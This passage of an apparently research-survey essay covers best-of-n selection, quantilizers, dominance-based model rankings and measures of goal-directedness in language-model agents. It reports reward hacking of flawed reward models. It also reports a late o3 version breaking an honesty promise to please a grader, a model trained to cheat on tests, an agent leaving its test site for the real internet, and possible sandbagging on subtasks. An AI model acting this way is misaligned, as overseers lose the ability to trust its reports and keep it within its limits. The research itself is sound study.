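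Relative majorization, which compares the methods' best chances of hitting a target of a given baseline probability, gives the same rankings here as first-order dominance. Under both methods, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its baseline probability never falls as the score rises, so the target of baseline probability t that each method is most likely to hit is the top-scoring fraction t of answers. Someone who knew how often each method gives each answer, but not the scores, would therefore rank the methods the same way.

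### The best of three or the top half?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two methods by dominance, but one follows from the formulas. The chance that at least one of n answers lands in the top fraction t is at most the smaller of nt and 1. If k is at least n, the top-1/k draw is at least as likely to land there for every t, so it dominates best-of-n.

If k is between 1 and n, the curves cross exactly once. For very small t, best-of-n reaches the top fraction t with a probability close to nt, which is more than the top-1/k draw's probability of kt. At t = 1/k, the top-1/k draw is certain to succeed and best-of-n isn't. There is only one crossing because, up to t = 1/k, the difference between the curves is concave and starts at zero.

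| Chance of reaching | Best-of-3 | Top-half draw |
|---|---|---|
| The top 10% | 0.271 | 0.200 |
| The top 25% | 0.578 | 0.500 |
| The top 38.2% | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| The top 50% | 0.875 | 1 |

Best-of-3 is more likely to give an excellent answer, but one time in eight all three samples are below the median, which never happens with the top-half draw. Three single-number measures give three different verdicts on this pair. (The table uses natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.)

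| Measure | Best-of-n | Top-1/k draw | n = 3 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimization power, nats | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 1 + ln k | 1.83 | 1.69 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline, nats | ln n − (n − 1)/n | ln k | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Chance of beating an ordinary answer | n/(n + 1) | 1 − 1/(2k) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Optimization power ranks best-of-3 above the top-half draw because it gives high scores to outcomes in a very small top fraction. The divergence ranks the top-half draw higher because that draw completely rules out half of the model's answers. With n = 3, optimization power ranks best-of-3 above the top-1/k draw for any k up to 2.30, while the divergence ranks the top-1/k draw higher for any k above 1.54. For large n, the two measures disagree when k is between about 0.37n and 0.66n.

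The chance of beating an ordinary answer is the average percentile of the chosen answer, so the tie in the last row means that the two methods have the same mean on the percentile scale. Since their curves also cross only once, best-of-3 is a mean-preserving spread of the top-half draw, and the top-half draw second-order dominates it.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the formulas for the divergence and the win rate. They prefer less divergence, because a model that stays close to its baseline is more likely to keep its other abilities. By this standard best-of-3 is better, because it achieves the same win rate with less divergence. They also found that the top-1/k draw raises the score more for the same amount of computation, and dominance explains why. One way to draw from the top 1/k is to keep sampling until an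 answer passes a threshold, which takes k samples on average. If k = n, both methods use n samples on average, and the top-1/n draw dominates. With an average of three samples, it beats an ordinary answer 83% of the time, against 75% for best-of-3.

The formula for the divergence of best-of-n is exact only if the model almost never repeats an answer. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is otherwise an upper bound, which can be very loose. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. Repeated answers can also make two incomparable selection methods comparable. With these two answers, we only need to compare the probability of getting the better one, which is 7/8 for best-of-3 and 1 for the top-half draw.

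### A limit on unlikely answers

Taylor wanted to limit the damage from a flawed score. A quantilizer never makes an answer more than k times as likely as the baseline does, so if answers do hidden harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most k times the baseline's. When the quantilizer draws from the top tenth of answers, k is 10.

Best-of-n also makes no answer more than n times as likely as ordinary sampling does, because each of its n samples has only the ordinary chance of being that answer. Any method that makes no answer more than k times as likely lands in the top fraction t of answers with probability at most kt or 1, whichever is smaller. A draw from the top 1/k reaches this bound for every t, so it dominates every other method with the same limit, including best-of-n when k = n. This is a version of Taylor's result that quantilizers are optimal among methods with this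 limit.

If we limit the number of samples instead, best-of-n dominates every other way of choosing from them, because it returns the highest-scoring answer in every batch. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this fact in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They also derive the quantilizer in a different way, by maximizing the average score minus a penalty for making answers more than M times as likely as before. The solution is exactly a draw from the top 1/M.

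The method approximates this draw by sampling N answers and choosing at random from the N/M with the highest scores. Judged by the reward model, the result beats an ordinary answer almost as often as the exact draw does, and the two rates differ by at most 1/N. The paper's further claim that the two distributions differ by at most 1/N in total variation is wrong. With N = M = 10, the method is the same as best-of-10, which lands outside the top tenth 35% of the time, while the exact draw never does. The method's advantage over best-of-N is that the possible harm from the reward model's mistakes depends on M, which stays fixed as N grows.

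Taylor's guarantee weakens when a system makes many decisions. One top-half draw at most doubles the probability of any answer, but ten draws can make a particular sequence of answers 1,024 times as likely. The guarantee also assumes that the score errs in a certain direction. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizers have the best worst-case guarantee when the score may overestimate true performance by any amount but can underestimate it only by a limited amount. If the opposite holds, either copying the baseline or maximizing the score has a better guarantee.

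Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three games, using a score that was a poor guide to real performance. They outperformed a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the score in all three games. They clearly beat simple imitation only in a game with a hopping robot, when they copied the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. This is decent evidence that quantilizers avoid a maximizer's worst failures, but weaker evidence that they improve on imitation.

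### High scores and good answers

The rankings so far concern the score, but users care about the true quality of the answers. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average quality of best-of-n as

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du from 0 to 1.

Q acts as a utility function over percentiles. If a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, Q never falls as the score rises, so a larger n never hurts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a reward model is optimal for best-of-n, although a less accurate one can be better for training a model. If Q falls anywhere, dominance on the score doesn't guarantee better answers.

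For example, suppose the top 1% of answers by score exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worth 0, the rest of the top half are worth 1, and the bottom half are worth 0.

| n or k | Quality of best-of-n | Quality of the top-1/k draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Judged by the score, each row dominates the one above, and in each row the top-1/k draw dominates best-of-n. But the quality of best-of-n answers peaks at n = 6. By n = 64, the top-1/k draw gives worse answers than both best-of-n and the model without selection, whose answers average 0.49 in quality.

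Gui and colleagues prove that V, the average true quality under best-of-n, has no more turns as n grows than Q has. If Q rises and then falls, we can stop increasing n when V first declines. Otherwise, the first peak may not be the highest. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, make the overly strong claim that, for any bounded measure of true quality, V either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.1% are worth 1, and all others are worth 0. Then V rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and then climbs towards 1.

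Gui and colleagues also show how the reward model's errors affect Q. Suppose the score is the true quality, which has an upper limit, plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, choosing from more answers keeps improving the average quality of the selected answer. If very large errors are common enough, an extreme score usually reflects an extreme error, and the average quality eventually falls back to that of an ordinary answer. Even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than choosing at random if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones.

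One study tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were worse on average than ordinary answers. All six were on a code-generation task. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, best-of-n did worse than a single sample from the start, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

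For n up to 32, serious failures were rare outside code. This is weak evidence about much larger n, because best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of answers. A flaw that affects only the top 0.1% hardly matters until n reaches the hundreds, and a test with 32 answers per prompt would probably miss it.

One remedy is *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 it returns an ordinary answer, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n. Raising λ always shifts probability towards the higher scores in a batch, so for fixed n the settings of λ also form a chain, with best-of-n at the top.

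A method lower in this chain can still give better results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidates on models that control robots. When the robot's dynamics were under-responsive, soft selection raised safely completed tasks from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When the model's outputs were noisy, safely completed tasks rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single setting was best on both measures for every type of error.

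Khalaf and colleagues found larger benefits in a test where they made the score misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With a well-chosen λ, soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at around n = 50. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, which served as the true measure of quality. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as n increased, and soft selection with a tuned λ reached the peak without the later decline. When the score consistently conflicted with true quality, λ = 0, which means no selection at all, worked best.

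Choosing λ this way requires some answers whose true quality is known. With such data, one can simply limit n instead. In the six bad combinations that Gui and colleagues found, limiting n improved correctness by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32, about as much as soft selection did.

### Testing dominance between language models

A language model's scores on a set of prompts also form a distribution, so dominance can rank models as well as selection methods. But we see only a sample of each model's scores, so two sampled curves may cross by chance even if one model dominates the other. The true curves may also cross by an amount too small to matter.

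Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, handle small crossings with a *violation ratio*. Suppose we want to know whether model X dominates model Y. For each p between 0 and 1, we find the score that each model stays at or below with probability p, called its p-quantile, and square the gap between the two. The violation ratio is the share of the total squared gap that comes from quantiles where X is behind:

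∫ max(Y's quantile − X's quantile, 0)² dp / ∫ (Y's quantile − X's quantile)² dp.

The ratio is 0 if X dominates and 1 if Y does. X *almost dominates* Y if the ratio is at most some tolerance below 1/2. For second-order dominance, the same formula uses running totals of the quantiles, starting from the worst.

Almost dominance can rank best-of-3 and the top-half draw, but the result depends on the scale. If we measure answers by percentile, the violation ratio for the top-half draw over best-of-3 is 0.17. The top-half draw therefore ranks higher at a tolerance of 0.25, one of the values Nitsure and colleagues use, but the pair is unranked at 0.08, their strictest nonzero tolerance. If we measure answers by optimization power instead, the violation ratio for best-of-3 over the top-half draw is 0.18, so best-of-3 ranks higher at a tolerance of 0.25. Unlike strict first-order dominance, almost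 dominance uses the distances between scores, so we have to justify the choice of scale.

To allow for sampling error, Nitsure and colleagues prove that the second-order ratio calculated from a large sample is approximately normally distributed around the true ratio. They estimate its spread with a *bootstrap*, which recalculates the ratio on 1,000 random resamples of the data, and accept a ranking only if the ratio is far enough below the tolerance. With 12 models there are 66 pairs to compare, and some would pass by luck, so they divide the permitted 5% error rate by the number of pairs.

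A test without a tolerance averages each model's violation ratios against all the others and ranks models by this average. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it replaces the partial order with a ranking by a single number. With only two models, the one with a violation ratio below 1/2 ranks higher, however much the curves cross. With more, the order of two models can depend on which others are included.

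Nitsure and colleagues compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions. They converted eight automatic measures of quality into percentiles and combined them into one score per answer. Flan-T5 came close to last in the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure that counts how often a model beats the others but not by how much. Flan-T5's worst answers were especially bad, which a count of wins can hide. The second-order dominance rankings agreed fairly well with a ranking based on ChatGPT's grades, with a rank correlation of 0.7 to 0.75 (1 means identical rankings), while the win-rate ranking agreed less well. ChatGPT's grades are also an imperfect score, so this agreement doesn't show that the rankings reflect true quality.

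A second experiment measured toxic language in about 200,000 completions from each of five models. MPT 30B ranked least toxic, followed by Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. First-order and second-order tests gave the same ranking. Scoring each prompt together with its completion moved Falcon from fourth to second, so the definition of the outcome affected the ranking more than the choice between the two tests.

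Combining several measures into one score can hide whether the same answers do well on all of them. Suppose two models are each accurate half the time and polite half the time. One may be accurate and polite in the same answers, while every answer from the other is either accurate or polite but not both. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) keeps the measures separate to capture such dependencies. Its test builds on the definition of dominance by pairing and measures how close one can come to pairing the two models' answers so that the first model's answer is at least as good as the second's on every measure. It again uses a bootstrap to allow for sampling error.

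## Language-model agents tested for goals

Dominance tests rank language models by how good their results are, but they don't test whether a model is pursuing a goal. To test that, researchers often suppose a particular goal and measure how well it predicts the system's behaviour. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. MacDermott and colleagues used this idea to define a numerical measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, and illustrated it with the mouse in the corridor.

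### Predicting a mouse from its goal

Suppose the mouse's goal is to get the cheese, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. A mouse with this goal may still be clumsy, so the goal alone doesn't predict how often it will succeed. For each level of expected utility the mouse could achieve, the measure therefore uses the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that achieves that level. This adds no assumptions about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence.

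For a single decision, these policies have the same form as Gottwald and Braun's deciders, with equal starting probabilities. Each action's probability is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), so the policy is random at β = 0, and a negative β makes worse actions more likely. The score is the improvement over random guessing when we choose the β that predicts best:

MEG = (highest average of ln π_β(action taken) for any β) − ln(1/number of actions),

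where π_β(action taken) is the probability that the policy gives to what the mouse actually did.

The even mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The policy with β = ln 2 does too, so it predicts the mouse best. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a very negative β predicts its movements perfectly.

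The score doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, because β is free and halving it cancels the effect of doubling them. If β were fixed at 1, the predicted chance of success under the supposed goal would be 88%, and doubling the utilities would raise it to 98%. A mouse that always succeeds would then seem more goal-directed, although its goal and behaviour were the same. Wentworth's measure had a similar flaw.

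The score is zero for a random policy and for any goal that the system's actions can't affect. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each one. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer task gives more chances to collect it.

### When nobody knows the goal

If we don't know the utility function, we can try many and keep the highest score. We can also specify just a target variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and try every utility function that depends on it. Only three matter here, because the mouse may prefer getting the cheese, prefer missing it or be indifferent.

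The choice of target can reverse a ranking, as we can see by calculating the scores for the mice from the previous examples.

| Target variable | Follow | Avoid | Always left | Coin flip | Even mouse | Lopsided mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese or no cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Mouse's final position | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Positions of mouse and cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

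Each row ranks the first four mice as majorization did with the same choice of outcome. The even and lopsided mice, which Blackwell's order leaves unranked, swap ranks between the first and second rows.

In the last row, every deterministic mouse gets the maximum score, because some utility function over the two positions fits whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, more generally, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if we allow enough utility functions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative.

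They also prove that if a decision today can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, the system must score at least as high when the target is tomorrow's state as when it is next week's. So we don't have to look far into the future to find evidence of a long-term goal, although we might mistake tomorrow's state for the final goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal in one corner without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it an extra square towards the cliff. They scored each policy both for the true reward and for the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find.

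In the first experiment, the agent took random actions some of the time. With 10% random actions, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the fitted utility function. With 50%, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9. The score for the true reward is probably so low because random mistakes are as likely to be disastrous as harmless, whereas an agent that cared about the reward would make disastrous mistakes less often.

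The second experiment used optimal policies but enlarged the goal from one square to four. The scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They generally fell, apart from a slight rise at the end, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. The fitted scores stayed between 32 and 36 because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which is consistent with those squares being its only goal.

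An outcome distribution alone doesn't show how easy a goal is to reach, but relative majorization accounts for this if the baseline is the distribution a random policy produces.

### Ability or effort?

A language model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

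(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly.

One study estimated models' ability from subtasks. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so measuring each block several times helps. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then adds errors from this test to the true heights and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. This estimates how well the model would do if it measured as carefully in the main task as in the separate test.

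Three other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model only had to name a good division. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were replaced at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. The third combined everything, including the measuring. In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. Newer models have since replaced all eight. The tests excluded reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

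Most models did worse than their abilities allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block in the larger tasks than when measuring was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without remeasuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers but did no better than the others when they also had to plan them, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

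The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened its performance.

First-order dominance wouldn't distinguish ability from effort. Suppose two models each find the tallest pair among three blocks 70% of the time, and random choice finds it a third of the time. If the first can't do better than 70% and the second could succeed every time, their scores are 1 and 0.55, but their outcome distributions are identical. We could still use dominance by comparing each model with its own simulated best effort. That would show whether the model falls short at every tower height or only at some, which a ratio of averages doesn't show.

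Both comparisons are valid only if the subtasks reveal the model's full ability. A model that measures carelessly in both tests, or deliberately does badly on the subtasks, looks incapable but fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask needs less motivation than a long task. The drop in measurements supports this assumption, but it doesn't show that any model did its best on the subtasks. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to answer briefly may be pursuing brevity very effectively when it stops measuring.

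### Looking inside the model

Researchers can look for goals in a model's written plans. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans from models playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1%, Kimi in 1.4% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned the objective, against 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini mentioned the objective more often when it already held more territories, so being ahead may explain some of the difference. A model can also pursue an objective without writing about it.

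Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both a model's behaviour and its internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move one square at a time through grids with walls, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model could see the whole grid. It chose the best move less often when the grid was larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference.

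Arghal and colleagues then added keys and doors. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% when there was no key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games it encountered in training.

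The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read what the model represented internally from its activity. The best type of probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map decoded by the probes, so the model may have been moving sensibly toward a goal whose position it represented slightly inaccurately.

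This is suggestive, but overall the decoded maps predicted the model's moves no better than the real grids did. With only four possible moves, some mistakes would match a slightly wrong map by chance. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but that makes it easier for any move to count as right. Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once. They have shown that the information is there, but not exactly how the model uses it.

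Probes could also decode some of the model's plans. A probe predicted the model's next move 42% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66% afterwards. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. After the reasoning, longer plans and the map became harder to decode, as if the model then mainly represented the next step.

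The causal evidence is stronger for short-term goals in programming. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B on 253 programming tasks, each with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, whose output indicated the next step before the model began to write it. They could turn this output into a correct description of the step more than 90% of the time, several words or symbols in advance.

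The researchers then copied the output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program. The model carried out the same step in C++ in up to 96% of cases, using different code. Another language model judged the results and counted partial matches as successes. This is evidence of a goal in a modest sense, meaning a state that forms before the action and leads to different actions in different settings.

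The Python and C++ programs are different outcomes if we compare their text, but the same outcome if we compare what they do. By the second standard, a program that the model copied from memory is also the same outcome, so an order on outcome distributions can't distinguish it from the planned one. The internal evidence doesn't identify a unique mechanism either. The 122 heads were enough for the model to carry out most steps when the researchers hid the instructions from nearly all the other heads in the upper layers. But the model did almost as well when they hid the instructions from those 122 heads instead, and it failed much more often only when they hid them from a larger set of 250.

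### Changing what the model believes

Psychologists have an older test for goals, called outcome devaluation. They train an animal or a person to do something for a reward and then make the reward worthless. A goal-directed action and a habit may look exactly the same before this change, but *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) explains that the goal-directed action then stops while the habit continues.

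Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. During training, a *grader* automatically scores a language model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to get a high score from the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers made two copies of each model and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and developers who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers used training instead of putting this information in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize it as a test.

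In one test, a model could finish a programming task only by breaking a promise to be honest. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training.

| Chance of breaking the promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version responded much more strongly to the grader's apparent preference. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

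No study seems to have applied majorization or Blackwell's order to language-model agents. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes only theoretical uses of Blackwell's order, in designing information policies and comparing AI systems' models of the world. The numbers for o3 are enough for a small example.

If both beliefs are equally common, the early version breaks its promise 32% of the time overall and the late version 48%. Majorization ranks the early version higher because its behaviour is more concentrated on one outcome. But this pooled distribution doesn't show that the late version's behaviour depends heavily on its beliefs.

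Blackwell's order keeps the two beliefs separate and ranks the late version higher. We can imitate the early version by watching the late one and reporting a broken promise 43% of the time when it breaks its promise and 22% of the time when it keeps it. This gives the early version's rates of 40% and 24%. We can't imitate the late version from the early one, because adding noise never widens the gap between the two rates. Each rate comes from about 300 runs, so sampling error is unlikely to change the ranking.

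The order wouldn't show whether the model acts for or against the grader, just as it doesn't distinguish the mouse that follows the cheese from the one that avoids it. It also wouldn't have helped until someone changed the model's beliefs, because a channel with only one input carries no information. The experimenters had to suspect that beliefs about the grader mattered before they could test whether they did.

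*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven language models pairs of writing tasks that were identical except for the promised result of success, such as saving a certain number of lives in one country or another. Judges who couldn't see the promised result then compared the quality of the work. If a model's preferences were goals in the ordinary sense, it should work harder for the result it prefers. The paper reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. So a goal that predicts a model's choices may not predict how hard it works.

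An agent's goal can also change during a run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest test, but every model drifted to some extent. A single outcome distribution for the whole run can't distinguish a small, steady error from a goal that changes halfway through. We would have to compare separate distributions for the beginning and the end.

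### Influence without a goal

The existing measure for language-model agents most similar to Blackwell's order is *empowerment*, which is how much an agent's actions affect what happens later. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) calculates the average mutual information between an agent's action and a later state of its environment, given the current state. This requires no goal, but it gives a single number that, unlike Blackwell's order, depends on how often the agent takes each action.

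Song and colleagues tested four models on websites built for research. In three of the four types of task, models with higher estimated empowerment also performed better, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. Online shopping tasks showed no clear relationship, perhaps because they required the models to reason about prices as well as find pages. Across all the web tasks, the correlation was only 0.39. The estimates also helped identify important moments without anyone specifying what to look for. An agent's estimated empowerment was much higher when it typed a valid username or password than when it typed an invalid one.

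A measure that ignores an agent's goal can count influence that doesn't help the agent complete its task. On one set of tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site in 40% of its runs and browsed the real internet, so it had plenty of influence over where it went but failed at its tasks. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, the smallest models invented many different invalid commands, and the different error messages these produced counted as influence. Blackwell's order could have the same problem, because an error message that identifies the command is highly informative about the action.

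### Is goal-directedness objective?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such test measures an objective property of a system. Its main argument is that we can describe a goal in more or less detail, and there is no general way to determine which description is the system's goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Each description predicts the same run down the corridor, and we can always add another detail.

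A second argument is that a measure that treats the rest of the world as a fixed environment leaves out how agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which may depend on what it expects the first to do. Including this soon makes the calculation too large, or requires assumptions about how the mice reason.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't settle what its goal is either. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might be searching for something yellow, which in its surroundings is always cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers given the networks' weights did no better than chance at telling which task each had learned.

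They conclude that a score measures how well a system fits the model used to describe it. Several goal-based descriptions may be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They suggest instead studying agents in realistic simulations with other agents, where goal-directed behaviour can emerge without anyone specifying a goal first.

The experiment with networks is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion because it shows only that two simple classifiers couldn't read a task from raw weights. Arghal et al. and Sen Sharma et al. read information from a model's activity while it was working, which is a different and apparently easier problem. The objection about other agents is also less serious than it looks, because we can hold the second mouse's behaviour fixed and treat it as part of the environment. The score then applies only to that opponent, but we can repeat the calculation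 for others.

The argument about descriptions is harder to answer. The best reply is that the score is relative but not subjective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives this reply, saying that a measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Once we specify the actions, the target, the possible utility functions and the environment, a system's score no longer depends on who calculates it. Similarly, a passenger walking through a train has different speeds relative to the train and to the ground, but neither speed is a matter of opinion.

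Experiments can also rule out some descriptions. If we replace the cheese with yellow wax, a mouse that wants food should behave differently from one that follows yellow objects, once they can tell wax from cheese. Højmark and colleagues similarly separated the grader's preferences from the developers'. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store and maintain them.

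This reply defends the measurements but doesn't show that a system has one true goal. After any finite number of experiments, several descriptions will still fit, and we will probably prefer the simplest. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this, since Dennett's account doesn't require a single true description. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions clearly. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a property that depends on a choice of description should be called "objective".

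For some pairs of systems, the choice of target can't reverse their order. In the table of mice, the mouse that always follows the cheese scores at least as high as the even mouse for all three targets.
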